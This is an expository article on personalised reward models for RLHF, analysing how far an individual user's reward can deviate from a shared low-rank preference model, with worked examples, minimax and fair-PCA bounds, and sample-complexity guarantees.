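# How far individual users' rewards can deviate from a shared low-rank preference model

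## Shared reward directions, user weights and what is left over

A reward model scores a language model's responses by how much people will like them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train the language model. Standard RLHF gives a response the same score for every user, while personalised reward models score it separately for each user. Many personalised models reduce the data they need by learning a small set of reward directions from all users together, so that users differ only in the weights they put on those directions.

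The model assumes that a few shared reward directions describe everyone's preferences well enough. A user who fits this assumption needs to answer only a handful of questions, but no choice of weights gives the right reward for a user who cares about something that none of the directions captures. How large that user's error can get, and what reduces it, depends on a few quantities that the model's structure makes easy to separate.

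### From comparisons to a personal reward

The training data are comparisons. A user sees a prompt x with two responses, y and y′, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns scores into choices. If r(x, y) is the score of a response, the probability that the user picks y over y′ is

P(y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

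Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The formula depends only on the difference in scores, called the margin, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Developers fit the scores by minimising the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), over all comparisons, where m is the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one.

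A single reward score for all users works poorly when they disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, and one that picks answers in proportion to their popularity leaves everybody unhappy about half the time.

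Training a separate model for each user would avoid this, but each user supplies too little data. In one split of PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, the average user contributed fewer than four training comparisons. The split comes from *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), whose method, low-rank reward modeling, is the simplest form of the shared construction.

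They start from a reward model that somebody has already trained, and freeze it. For every prompt and response the frozen model gives an embedding e(x, y), a list of d = 4,096 numbers. On top of it they learn a matrix V with d rows and k columns. Each column is a reward direction, and the inner product of the embedding with a column scores the response on that direction. User u has a head w_u, a list of k weights, and the user's reward is the weighted sum of the k scores:

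r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u.

The rank k is the number of shared directions. With 1,000 users and ten directions, the model learns about 51,000 numbers, against 4.1 million if each user had a full vector of 4,096. Bose and colleagues fit V and all the heads together. They average the loss within each user before summing over users, so each user counts equally, however many comparisons they made. For a new user, they keep V fixed and fit only the k weights. They choose k by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50. They also require the weights in each head to be non-negative and sum to one, a constraint that matters for users with unusual tastes.

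Recommender systems have long used the same idea. They treat the table of users' scores for items as a low-rank matrix, the product of a matrix with a few weights per user and a matrix with a few features per item. This does not work directly for language models because the items are all possible prompts and responses, too many to give each its own column. Applying the shared directions to an embedding of the prompt and response solves this problem.

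Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same form from the table of users' answers in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. In their method, PReF, the directions are k base reward functions that a neural network computes from the prompt and response. They write users' answers as a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Training starts from a low-rank factorisation of this matrix and refines both factors by maximum likelihood. A new user's weights then come from an ordinary logistic regression on ten to twenty answers, with the system picking the questions whose answers are most uncertain. More base functions can express finer differences between users but require more answers from each. Barreto and colleagues proposed the same architecture at about the same time, calling it the reward-feature model.

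The pattern also covers methods that change the network's internal weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a large model with little compute, keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give all users the same first factor and each user their own second factor. The shared factor corresponds to V and the personal factor to the head. Because the adapter only adds to the starting model, only the user's difference from that model has to fit the shared directions.

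Researchers still use these models as baselines. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests LoRe with eight directions and PReF with sixteen on the same frozen embeddings, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) compares a probabilistic variant of the factorised form with both. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fault in the released preprocessing code affected the accuracies first published for LoRe, so readers should treat those figures with care.

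Eldagla and colleagues also point out that replacing V with VR and each head w_u with R⁻¹w_u, for any invertible k-by-k matrix R, leaves every user's reward unchanged. When the weights can take any sign and size, the data therefore determine only the span of V's columns (the set of all their linear combinations), which is the shared subspace, and not the individual columns. In such a model, we can ask how far a user lies from the subspace, but not whether the user fits "direction three".

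### The residual

Suppose user u's true reward is linear in the embedding, so that the true score of a response is e(x, y)ᵀθ_u, where θ_u is a vector of d numbers. Let Θ be the d × N matrix whose columns are the vectors of all N users. If every column lay in one k-dimensional subspace, Θ would have rank at most k and the shared model could reproduce every user's reward exactly. Real users' vectors need not lie in such a subspace.

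The singular value decomposition of Θ measures how close the users' vectors come to lying in a low-dimensional subspace. It gives a sequence of perpendicular directions. The users' vectors have the largest total squared length along the first direction, and each later direction maximizes the same total among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The singular value σ_j is the square root of the total squared length along direction j. The first k directions span the k-dimensional subspace that loses the least squared length over all users, and Liu and colleagues take this subspace as the target a shared model should learn.

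Let P be the projection on this subspace. It sends θ_u to Pθ_u, the nearest vector that the shared directions can form. The remainder θ_u − Pθ_u is the user's residual, which is perpendicular to all the shared directions. Its squared length,

b_u = ‖θ_u − Pθ_u‖²,

measures how far the user deviates. Liu and colleagues define the same quantity for their adapters, as the squared distance between a user's true adapter and that user's part of the best rank-k approximation.

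Suppose the embedding has three coordinates, for how concise, how formal and how humorous a response is, and the shared subspace covers the first two. (Learned directions come without names, although Shenfeld and colleagues got similar labels when they asked GPT-4 to describe their model's base functions.) A user with the reward vector (1.0, 0.5, 1.2) has the projection (1.0, 0.5, 0) and the residual (0, 0, 1.2), so b_u is 1.44, a little over half of the vector's squared length of 2.69. Even if the model learns this user's taste for concise and formal prose perfectly, it misses their preference for humor, which has the largest weight.

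The definition does not cover misfit caused by the frozen embedding itself. If the embedding does not encode humour at all, no vector θ_u can express the user's taste for it, and even a model trained on that user alone would fail. Barreto and colleagues may have run into this problem. They took a reward model trained without regard to who gave which answer and refitted its last layer to each new user from ten examples, but it predicted no better than the unadapted model. They attributed this to the model's features, which had not been trained to distinguish users. Ten examples are also very few for fitting a whole layer of weights, so a noisy fit could also explain the result.

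### Three errors, and the data that reduce them

In practice developers learn V from a finite set of comparisons, and its span differs somewhat from the best subspace. Let Q be the projection on the span they actually learned. The gap between the user's true vector and the fitted one then splits exactly into three parts:

θ_u − V w_u = (θ_u − Pθ_u) + (Pθ_u − Qθ_u) + (Qθ_u − V w_u).

The last bracket is the error in the user's own weights. The head has only k weights, and the user's n comparisons determine them, so this error shrinks as the user answers more questions. Other users' answers don't directly reduce it. The middle bracket is the error in the learned subspace. The Nn comparisons from all N users reduce this error, provided that enough users express each of the k directions. In a large population, one person's answers barely affect it.

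The first bracket is the residual, and collecting more comparisons does not reduce it. Accordingly, in the bound that Liu and colleagues prove for a single user, b_u is a separate term that is not divided by N or n. A larger k can lower the residual, since a bigger subspace is at least as close to users' vectors on average, but it also adds parameters to estimate in each head and columns to the shared matrix. A change in the population can lower it too. For example, if many people who enjoy humour join the service, humour may become one of the first k directions.

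Some theoretical work assumes that there is no residual. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a single shared representation can express every user's true reward exactly. b_u is then zero for every user, and only the two estimation errors remain. Guarantees of this type help show how fast a model learns the rewards of users who fit the shared representation, but they don't cover users who don't fit it.

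A head fitted by logistic loss on unlimited data converges to the weights that best predict the user's choices on the pairs that user saw, and these generally differ from the projection Qθ_u. Suppose the concise responses in those pairs tend to be dry. The user above, who likes humour, will often reject them, so the fitted weight on conciseness will be below its true value of 1.0. The shared directions then partly substitute for the residual, which improves predictions on typical pairs but worsens them on unusual pairs where the concise response is also the funny one. The distance b_u is therefore an imperfect guide to how many choices a model will get wrong.

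### When the residual changes a choice

A reward vector matters only through the margins it produces. If Δ = e(x, y) − e(x, y′) is the difference between two responses' embeddings, the user's true margin is the sum of a shared margin, ΔᵀPθ_u, and a residual margin, Δᵀ(θ_u − Pθ_u). A perfectly trained shared model that has converged to the projection Pθ_u reproduces only the shared margin.

The earlier user with the vector (1.0, 0.5, 1.2) now compares two responses, where y is more concise than y′ by 0.4, more formal by 0.2 and less humorous by 1. The shared margin is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.5, so the model predicts that the user picks y with probability 0.62. The residual margin is −1 × 1.2 = −1.2, which makes the true margin −0.7. The user therefore picks y with probability only 0.33, so the model predicts the wrong preference for this pair.

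The model predicts the wrong choice only when the residual margin has the opposite sign to the shared margin and is larger in size. If y were less humorous by only 0.25, the residual margin would be −0.3 and the true margin +0.2. The model would still predict the likelier choice, but with a probability of 0.62 instead of the true 0.55. If y were funnier by 1, the true margin would be +1.7 and the true probability 0.85, so the model would predict the likelier choice but underestimate its probability. If the two responses were equally funny, the residual margin would be zero.

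The size of the residual margin is at most √b_u times the length of the part of Δ outside the shared subspace. Whenever the shared margin exceeds this bound, the model predicts the right choice, whatever the direction of the residual. A user with a large b_u can therefore get good predictions on most prompts and bad ones on the few where the choice depends on the preference the model is missing. Averaging accuracy over all of that user's comparisons will hide this difference. Two users with the same b_u can also have quite different accuracies if their prompts differ, for example if one asks for jokes and the other for tax advice.

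### A rare preference can lie inside the subspace

A simulation by Barreto and colleagues shows why deviating from the shared model is different from having preferences that few others share. They fixed thirteen features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, and defined each user by thirteen signs, +1 for a feature the user likes and −1 for one the user dislikes. A user likes each feature with the same probability p, independently of the rest.

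If p = 0.9 and, for simplicity, the thirteen features are perpendicular and equally scaled, a user who dislikes all thirteen appears about once in ten trillion draws. That user's vector is exactly the negative of the vector for a user who likes everything, whose list is the most common. With k = 1, the best shared direction for this population weights all features equally. Both vectors lie in the subspace it spans, so even the rarest user has b_u = 0. Users who dislike exactly one feature make up 37% of the population but lie outside that subspace, each with b_u = 3.7 out of a squared length of 13.

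The support rate measures how rare a user's preferences are by how often other users agree with them. A low support rate can harm a user, for instance when too few people express a direction for the model to learn it accurately. This harm comes from error in the learned subspace, which more data can reduce. Testing on users with rare preferences does not by itself show what happens to users with large residuals.

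The rare user in this example needs a negative weight on the shared direction, which LoRe does not allow. With one column and weights that must sum to one, all users get the same reward. Eldagla and colleagues tested the effect of this restriction on simulated users whose preferences were often opposed. At k = 1, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices, no better than chance, while their own model, which allows weights of either sign, predicted 89%. LoRe needed a second column to catch up, since two columns that point in opposite directions can represent the same opposed preferences as one column with signed weights. In a model like LoRe, a user's reward vector must therefore lie in the span of the columns and also point in a direction that a mixture of them with non-negative weights can reach.

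## Approximation error at a fixed rank: the average user and the worst-fit user

Suppose for now that the developers know every user's true reward vector, so there is no estimation error, only the residual. They can choose the k directions to minimize either the average residual or the largest one, and these two choices can produce very different subspaces.

### The smallest possible average

The Eckart-Young theorem, a standard result on matrix approximation, settles the question for the average. Write ‖·‖_F² for the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. Over all matrices B of rank at most k,

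min ‖Θ − B‖_F² = σ_{k+1}² + σ_{k+2}² + …

The right-hand side is the tail energy. Projecting every column of Θ on the first k singular directions attains the minimum. Column u of Θ − B is then user u's residual, so the left-hand side adds up b_u over all users. Dividing by N gives

(b_1 + … + b_N) / N = tail energy / N,

and no other choice of k directions gives a lower average.

Malykhin (2022), in *Widths and rigidity*, gives a short proof of the theorem in this averaged form. For any k-dimensional subspace, let μ_j be the squared length of the j-th singular direction's projection onto it. The subspace captures a total squared length of μ_1σ_1² + μ_2σ_2² + … from the users' vectors. Since each μ_j lies between 0 and 1 and they sum to k, this total is largest when μ_j = 1 for the k largest singular values and 0 for the rest. The residual is the squared length not captured, so the same choice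 minimizes it.

### Bounds on the worst-fit user

The worst-fit user's residual is at least as large as the average. It also has an upper bound. Cape, Tang and Priebe (2017), in *The two-to-infinity norm and singular subspace geometry with applications to high-dimensional statistics*, show that no row of a matrix is longer than the matrix's largest singular value. If we arrange the residuals as rows, one per user, the largest singular value of that matrix is σ_{k+1}. So, under the subspace that is best on average,

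tail energy / N ≤ max b_u ≤ σ_{k+1}².

The upper bound holds because the squared components of all users' residuals along any one direction sum to at most σ_{k+1}². The worst-fit user's residual alone contributes b_u to the sum along its own direction, so b_u cannot exceed σ_{k+1}².

Populations with identical singular values can fall at opposite ends of this range. For example, suppose 100 users have reward vectors of length one in a two-dimensional space, and let k = 1.

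- In population A, 99 users have the vector (1, 0) and one user has (0, 1).
- In population B, 50 users have the vector (0.995, 0.1) and 50 have (0.995, −0.1).

The squared singular values are 99 and 1 in both populations (taking 0.995 as the square root of 0.99), and the best single direction is the first axis. The average squared residual is therefore 0.01 in both. In population A, 99 users have no residual and the last user has a squared residual of 1, which equals σ_2². In population B, every user has a squared residual of 0.01, so the worst-fit user is no worse than average. A developer who looks only at the singular values cannot tell the two populations apart, even though the worst squared residual is 100 times larger in A.

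The tail energy limits how many users the model can fit badly. The users' squared residuals sum to the tail energy, so at most (tail energy)/t users can have a squared residual of t or more. If the tail energy is 1, for example, at most one user can have a squared residual of 1, and at most ten can have a squared residual of 0.1 or more.

### Ninety users, nine users and one user

Suppose 100 users have reward vectors of length one. Ninety care only about conciseness, nine only about formality, and one only about humor. The three features are perpendicular axes, so the squared singular values of the matrix of reward vectors are 90, 9 and 1.

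At rank 1, the concise axis gives the lowest average residual. The 90 users on it have no residual and the other ten each have a residual of 1, so the average is 0.10 and the worst is 1. No user reaches the upper bound, σ_2² = 9, because nine of those ten users share the second singular direction, and no user's residual can be longer than their whole vector.

If the shared direction is a unit vector v = (v_1, v_2, v_3), a user on axis i has a squared residual of 1 − v_i². The three values of v_i² add up to one, so the smallest is at most 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only when all three are equal. The direction that minimises the worst residual is therefore (1, 1, 1)/√3, up to sign changes, and it gives every user a squared residual of 2/3. The worst squared residual falls from 1 to 0.67, but the average rises from 0.10 to 0.67.

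The choice of shared direction also changes the predictions. With the concise axis, the ten other users project to zero, so the model scores all responses equally for them and gives every choice a probability of 0.5. With the compromise direction (1, 1, 1)/√3, all 100 users project to the same vector, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so minimising the worst residual removes all personalisation. The model now predicts correctly for the user who likes humour when two responses differ only in humour. But suppose one of the 90 users compares y with y′, where y is more concise by 1 but less formal and less humorous by 1 each. The true margin is +1 and the model's margin is −1/3, so the model predicts the wrong choice.

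Directions in between trade a higher average residual for a lower worst residual. To lower the worst residual from 1 to 1 − s, both v_2² and v_3² must be at least s, which leaves 1 − 2s for the concise axis. The average residual is then 0.10 + 1.7s, so each reduction of 0.01 in the worst residual adds 0.017 to the average.

### Kolmogorov width

Mathematicians have studied the minimax problem since 1936, when Andrey Kolmogorov introduced what is now the Kolmogorov width. For a set K of vectors, it is

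d_k(K) = the minimum, over subspaces Q of dimension at most k, of the largest distance from a vector in K to Q.

If K contains the users' reward vectors, d_k(K)² is the smallest worst-case residual that any k shared directions can achieve. It is at least the lowest possible average residual and at most the worst residual under the subspace that is best on average. Unlike the average, it depends on which vectors occur, not on how many users have each one, so the minimax direction in the example would stay the same even if 90 million users cared only about concision.

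*Low-dimensional approximation of uniformly bounded orthonormal systems* (Malykhin, 2026) shows that N perpendicular unit vectors have a width of exactly √(1 − k/N) when approximated with k shared directions. This follows from Eckart-Young, which implies that the average squared residual is at least 1 − k/N for every k-dimensional subspace, so the worst squared residual is too. Three tastes and one direction give a squared width of 2/3, as in the example. If 1,000 users had perpendicular tastes, ten shared directions would leave a worst squared residual of at least 0.99, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 900 directions. Malykhin calls such sets rigid, meaning that no subspace of much lower dimension approximates them well.

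When k is smaller than d, no choice of k shared directions can fit every possible user well. Some possible reward vector is always perpendicular to all of them, so their best approximation of it is zero. Tikhomirov's theorem, which *Kolmogorov widths of balls in mixed norms* (2025) restates, says that if the vectors fill a whole ball, no subspace of lower dimension approximates the ball better than the single point zero does. Any better guarantee requires an assumption about which users exist.

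Finding the minimax subspace is also much harder than finding the average-optimal one, for which a singular value decomposition suffices. Deshpande, Tulsiani and Vishnoi (2009), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Subspace Approximation*, collect the known results:

- For a small fixed k, polynomial-time algorithms come as close to the smallest worst distance as one likes.
- For k = d − 1, it is NP-hard to come within any constant factor of it. No polynomial-time algorithm can do so unless P = NP.
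- For any k, a polynomial-time algorithm comes within a factor of order √(log N). For the squared residual b_u, this factor becomes log N.

Their own algorithm minimises the sum of the p-th powers of the users' distances, for any p of at least 2. Setting p = 2 minimises the average squared residual, and larger values put more weight on badly fitting users. A developer can choose p to balance the fit for the average user against the fit for the worst-fit user, but the guarantee weakens as p grows, with a factor of roughly √(2p/e).

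*High-Dimensional Geometric Streaming for Nearly Low Rank Data* (2024) gives a streaming algorithm that uses a selected subset of the points to estimate the smallest achievable maximum distance from the points to a k-dimensional subspace. The subspace need not pass through the origin. The approximation factor is of order √k · log(Nκ′), where κ′ depends on how unevenly the data spread over the leading directions.

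### Fair PCA: comparing each group with its own best fit

Research on fairness has studied the same conflict for groups of people. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects data onto the k directions that give the smallest average squared residual. In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) applied PCA to a collection of face photographs and found larger average residuals for women than for men. The gap remained when the researchers sampled men and women with equal probability, so unequal numbers alone do not explain it.

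Samadi and colleagues rejected the remedy of minimising the larger of the two groups' average residuals, because one group may fit badly whatever the subspace. Suppose group A's unit vectors are spread evenly around a plane, while group B's all lie on one axis of that plane. At rank 1, group A's average residual is 0.5 for every direction in the plane. Group B's is 0 if the shared direction is its own axis, and 0.5 if the direction is 45 degrees away. The larger average is 0.5 in both cases, so the minimax criterion does not favour the direction that fits group B perfectly, even though choosing it would not worsen group A's fit.

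They instead measure what a group loses by sharing. Let A be the matrix of a group's vectors, Â its best rank-k approximation when fitted alone, and U_A its approximation under the shared subspace. The group's loss is

loss(A, U_A) = ‖A − U_A‖_F² − ‖A − Â‖_F².

Fair PCA chooses the shared rank-k approximation that minimises the larger of the two groups' losses, each divided by group size. In the example, group A's loss is always zero, so fair PCA picks group B's axis.

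Samadi and colleagues prove that at any solution for two groups, the average losses are equal:

loss(A, U_A)/|A| = loss(B, U_B)/|B|.

Suppose that group A's loss were strictly larger than the other group's. Small changes to the subspace would leave it larger, so the solution would have to be a local minimum of group A's error. But the PCA error has the same value at every local minimum, so group A would have its best possible fit and a loss of zero. The other group's loss would then have to be negative, which is impossible.

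They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for two groups. It returns either an optimal rank-k solution or a rank-(k + 1) solution that has equal losses for the two groups and matches the best value possible at rank k. For G groups, their algorithm needs at most k + G − 1 dimensions to match the best rank-k value. With more than two groups, there may be no optimal solution that gives every group the same loss.

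The same research group later improved both guarantees. The algorithms solve a relaxed problem that allows the model to include a direction partially, with a weight between 0 and 1, and the extra dimensions come from these partial directions. Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness*, prove that two groups need no extra dimension. For G groups, the number of extra dimensions is at most

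s = ⌊√(2G + 1/4) − 3/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Three groups need at most one extra dimension, and ten need at most three. The result covers several criteria, including the loss relative to a group's own best fit and the raw error. They also show that the problem of maximising the smallest squared length captured for any group is NP-hard, even at rank 1, when the number of groups is not fixed in advance.

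### A penalty for the worst group

Fair PCA considers only the group with the largest loss, and ordinary PCA considers only the average. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, combine the two. For a projection P they minimise

R(P) + λB(P),

where R(P) is the average squared residual and B(P) is the largest regret, their name for a group's average loss relative to its own best fit. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary PCA, and a very large λ approaches fair PCA.

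Their main result is that, if a certain coefficient ζ_0 is positive, a small penalty λ lowers the largest regret by about 2ζ_0λ and raises the average residual by only about ζ_0λ². The worst group's regret can therefore be reduced slightly with almost no increase in the average residual. The result requires a gap between the k-th and the next singular value, so that ordinary PCA has a unique solution.

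If ζ_0 is zero, ordinary PCA stays optimal until λ reaches some positive threshold. Whether ζ_0 is zero depends on how the worst group's vectors lie relative to the shared subspace. If one user alone has the largest residual, ζ_0 is positive when that user's vector lies partly inside the subspace and partly outside, because tilting the subspace slightly towards the user shortens the residual at once. If the vector is perpendicular to the subspace, a small tilt hardly helps, and ζ_0 is zero. When several users tie for the largest residual, ζ_0 can also be zero because a tilt that helps one may hurt another.

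Suppose 99 users have the vector (1, 0), one user has (0.6, 0.8), and k = 1. Ordinary PCA leaves the last user with a residual of 0.64. A penalty of λ = 0.1 lowers it to 0.59 and raises the average residual from 0.0064 to 0.0088. The worst-fit user's residual falls by about twenty times as much as the average rises, but that user is still badly fitted.

In the population of 90, 9 and 1 users, by contrast, all ten badly fitting users are perpendicular to the shared direction. With the trade-off rate of 1.7 from before, the penalised criterion is 0.10 + λ + (1.7 − λ)s. For any λ below 1.7, the best choice is still s = 0, so the penalty has no effect. Above 1.7, it jumps to s = 1/3, where everyone has a residual of 2/3. A small penalty therefore helps users who partly fit the shared directions, but not these ten, who do not fit them at all.

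Xu and colleagues also show that, under a similar gap condition, their solution equals ordinary PCA with changed group weights, and that only the groups with the largest regret receive extra weight. Developers can then apply the penalty in a familiar way, by counting some groups more heavily in the average. But the condition can fail. In the example, reaching the compromise direction would require giving the three tastes equal total weight. All three singular values would then be equal and every direction would have the same weighted average residual, so reweighting alone would not single out the compromise.

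### When every user is a group of one

Personalised reward models are meant to serve individuals, so it is natural to treat each user as a group. One direction is enough to fit a single user's vector exactly, so the second term in the loss is zero and the user's loss or regret is b_u. Fair PCA then minimises the worst residual, which is the Kolmogorov width problem again.

Samadi and colleagues' objection to raw error does not apply here, because no individual is impossible to fit. A related problem remains, however, because users with longer vectors count for more. Suppose two users have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2). The single direction that minimises the larger residual gives both users a squared residual of 0.8, which is 80% of the first user's squared length but only 20% of the second's. In the Bradley-Terry model, a longer vector means larger margins and more predictable choices, so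 the minimax criterion favours users who choose consistently over users whose preferences are weak. Dividing each b_u by the squared length of the user's vector would remove this advantage.

The guarantees also weaken when each user is a separate group. With 100 users, the bound by Tantipongpipat and colleagues allows up to 12 extra dimensions. With 1,000 users it allows up to 43, which is far fewer than the 999 under the earlier bound but still a large increase for a model with ten directions. In the 90, 9 and 1 population, a guarantee with 12 extra dimensions is useless because three dimensions already contain everyone.

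Tantipongpipat and colleagues also give a version that stays at rank k. If users' vectors have length one and k is larger than s, it captures for every user at least 1 − s/k of the squared length that the best rank-k subspace captures for its worst-fit user. With 1,000 users and k = 50, the guaranteed fraction is 14%.

Equal losses for everyone are no longer guaranteed, but a weaker version of the result still holds. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila, 2025) proves that when fair PCA picks a single direction, at least two groups share the largest loss. If each group is a single user, at least two users therefore share the largest loss.

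In ordinary PCA, raising k adds a direction and keeps the earlier ones. Minimax subspaces lack this property. In the 90, 9 and 1 population, for example, no optimal plane contains any of the optimal single directions. A developer who adds a direction may therefore have to replace the old ones and refit every user's weights. Matakos and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing fair directions one at a time, each perpendicular to those already chosen, so that the subspaces are nested, but the result may not be the best subspace at a given rank. They also centre each group's data on its own mean first. This would turn a group of one into the zero vector, so developers would have to leave that step out.

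Xu and colleagues assume in their statistical results that each group has many observed vectors. Their error bound for a group shrinks as the number of members grows, and for a group with one member it is larger than the quantity they are estimating. When the estimates of the reward vectors are noisy, a minimax method can easily fit the user with the largest estimation error instead of the user with the most unusual preferences. An average over many users is less sensitive to one bad estimate.

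### Inside the subspace but out of reach

So far, each user's head could contain any k numbers. In LoRe, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so a user's reward vector V w_u is a weighted average of the columns of V. These averages form the convex hull of the columns, which is a line segment for two columns and a triangle for three. The hull covers only part of the shared subspace.

If P now stands for the projection on the span of the columns, the smallest possible squared error for a user is

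b_u + (distance from Pθ_u to the convex hull)².

The two parts add up exactly because the residual is perpendicular to the subspace that contains the hull. A user with b_u = 0 can still have a large error from the second part.

Let the columns be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hull the segment between them. The columns span the plane, so b_u = 0 for every user in it. A user with the vector (1, 0.5) is not on the segment, but the segment contains (2/3, 1/3), which points in the same direction, so the model can predict the more likely choice for every pair, although its probabilities will be too close to 0.5. The fit is much worse for a user with the vector (−1, 0), who dislikes concise responses and cares about nothing else. The nearest point on the segment is (0, 1), at a squared distance of 2, so the model would rank responses by formality, which this user doesn't care about.

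With unrestricted weights, the smallest possible squared error is at most the squared length of the user's vector, which is the error when all weights are zero. LoRe's constraint rules out all-zero weights, so the model can produce the zero reward only if the hull contains the origin. To reach every direction in an m-dimensional subspace, the model needs at least m + 1 columns arranged around the origin. This is why LoRe needed a second column to represent opposed preferences. These geometric facts do not determine how much the constraint affects accuracy for real users.

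The average-optimal result changes too, because the model may not reach an average squared error of tail energy/N. That value is still a lower bound, since the hull of k columns lies in a subspace of dimension at most k. With one column, everyone in the 90, 9 and 1 population receives the same reward vector. The average squared error is smallest when this vector is the mean of the users' vectors, (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), but it is still 0.18, compared with the lower bound of 0.10. The user who likes humour has a squared error of 1.80, compared with 1 for a model that gives every response the same score.

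## Sample-complexity guarantees for personalised reward models

Developers don't know users' true reward vectors and have to estimate them from comparisons. A sample-complexity guarantee bounds the error that remains after N users have each answered n comparisons. The existing guarantees differ in how they treat the residual. Park and colleagues assume it is zero, Barreto and colleagues average over it, and only Liu and colleagues include a separate term for it in each user's bound.

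### Exact sharing

In the model of Park and colleagues, the k shared scores come from a learned function ψ of the frozen embedding, which need not be linear:

r_u(x, y) = ψ(e(x, y))ᵀ w_u.

The developers fit ψ and the heads together by maximum likelihood, assuming that a single ψ in the set they search can express all N users' true rewards.

The guarantee concerns the language model that developers train on the estimated reward. Let J(π; r_u) be the average true reward that user u gets from a policy π, which is a way of choosing responses. The value gap is J for a target policy, such as the best one for this user, minus J for the trained policy.

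Choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward is risky because it may favour responses that the reward model overrates. The researchers use pessimistic policy selection instead. They collect all reward functions whose margins on the users' comparisons are close to the fitted margins. For each policy, they find the smallest advantage over a reference policy under any of these reward functions, then choose the policy whose smallest advantage is largest. If policy A has an estimated advantage of 1.0 that could be as low as 0.1, and policy B has one of 0.8 that could be as low as 0.6, they choose B.

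With probability at least 1 − δ, every user's value gap is then at most a constant times

C_u √( k log(M/δ)/(Nn) + (k + log(N/δ))/n ),

plus a regularisation term under the root that can be as small as one likes. The first term is the error in ψ, which all Nn comparisons reduce, and the second is the error in the user's head. M measures the size of the class of reward functions. For linear ψ, log(M/δ) is of order k(d + N), up to a logarithmic factor. C_u is the concentrability coefficient, which is large when the comparisons rarely include the kind of response that the target policy gives. In one standard case, if no response is more than ten times as common under the target policy as in the data, C_u is at most √10.

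With 1,000 users, d = 4,096 and k = 10, the two terms total about 520/n, compared with 4,096/n for fitting each user separately. Sharing therefore cuts the number of comparisons per user to about an eighth, if we ignore constants and logarithms. But the constants are large. In the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between −1 and 1, Park and colleagues' definitions imply a factor of about 6,400 on the first term, and this factor grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The bound is useful for seeing how the error scales, but not for predicting its size for a real user.

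The theorem also requires diverse heads, so that every one of the k directions matters to enough users for the model to learn it.

The guarantee assumes that all N users share the representation exactly, so strictly speaking it no longer applies to anyone if even one user has a residual. A second theorem covers new users, for whom the algorithm keeps the learned ψ and fits only a head. This theorem doesn't list exact sharing as a condition, but the algorithm estimates the new user's true head, which exists only if the shared representation can express that user's reward.

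Park and colleagues also analyse a less resource-intensive method that sorts users into clusters and trains one reward model per cluster. The bound for this method does include a measure of misfit, called label discrepancy, which compares how well reward functions predict a user's choices with how well they predict the cluster's choices. But the discrepancy enters only as an average over users, and the bound limits only the sum of all users' value gaps. The analysis still assumes that users share ψ exactly.

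### A guarantee for the population average

Barreto and colleagues treat users as random draws from a population. N raters come from this population and each answers n comparisons. The loss is the logistic loss, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and L(c) is the average loss of a predictor c over the whole population. If ĉ is the predictor with the lowest training loss and c* is the best one in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ

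L(ĉ) ≤ L(c*) + 2E + 4α, where E = [g + √(g² + 18Ng(s_w/n + s_b))] / (3N).

Here s_w is the variance of the loss within each user, averaged over users, and s_b is the variance across users of each user's average loss. The term g = ln(2M_α/δ) depends on M_α, the number of predictors needed to come within α of every predictor in the class.

More comparisons per rater reduce only the within-user part, s_w/n, while more raters reduce all of E, at a rate of 1/√N. For a single fixed predictor, M_α = 1 and E bounds the gap between training loss and population loss. In this case, if s_w = 0.05, s_b = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, E is 0.068 with 60 raters and ten comparisons each. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons per rater lowers E only to 0.061, while recruiting ten times as many raters lowers it to 0.016. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comes from a newly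 drawn rater.

This analysis doesn't require exact sharing, so it allows for misfit. The misfit contributes to L(c*), the lowest average loss the class can reach, which the theorem does not bound. Suppose that under c*, 99% of users have an expected loss of 0.20, and the other 1% have large residuals and an expected loss of 0.60. Then L(c*) is 0.204, so the badly fitted users raise the average by only 0.004 even though their loss is three times that of the others.

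The guarantee covers new users only if they come from the same population as the raters. Even then, the bound applies to a fixed predictor, and developers still have to fit a head for each new user. Barreto and colleagues point out that the bound extends to new users if the predictor includes the step of fitting a head from a few examples, both during training and afterwards. In their experiments, they instead learned the raters' heads together with the features and fitted new users' heads later, so the extended bound does not strictly cover what they tested.

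### Tests of the reward-feature model

They tested on the simulated users described earlier, who like or dislike each of thirteen features of a response. They trained Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, on about 61,000 response pairs with choices from 60 raters, then fitted heads for 500 new users. With 32 learned directions, the model predicted 55% of the new users' choices after one answer, 59% after five, 71% after ten, 77% after thirty and 79% after ninety. Accuracy also rose with the number of raters, as the theory predicts.

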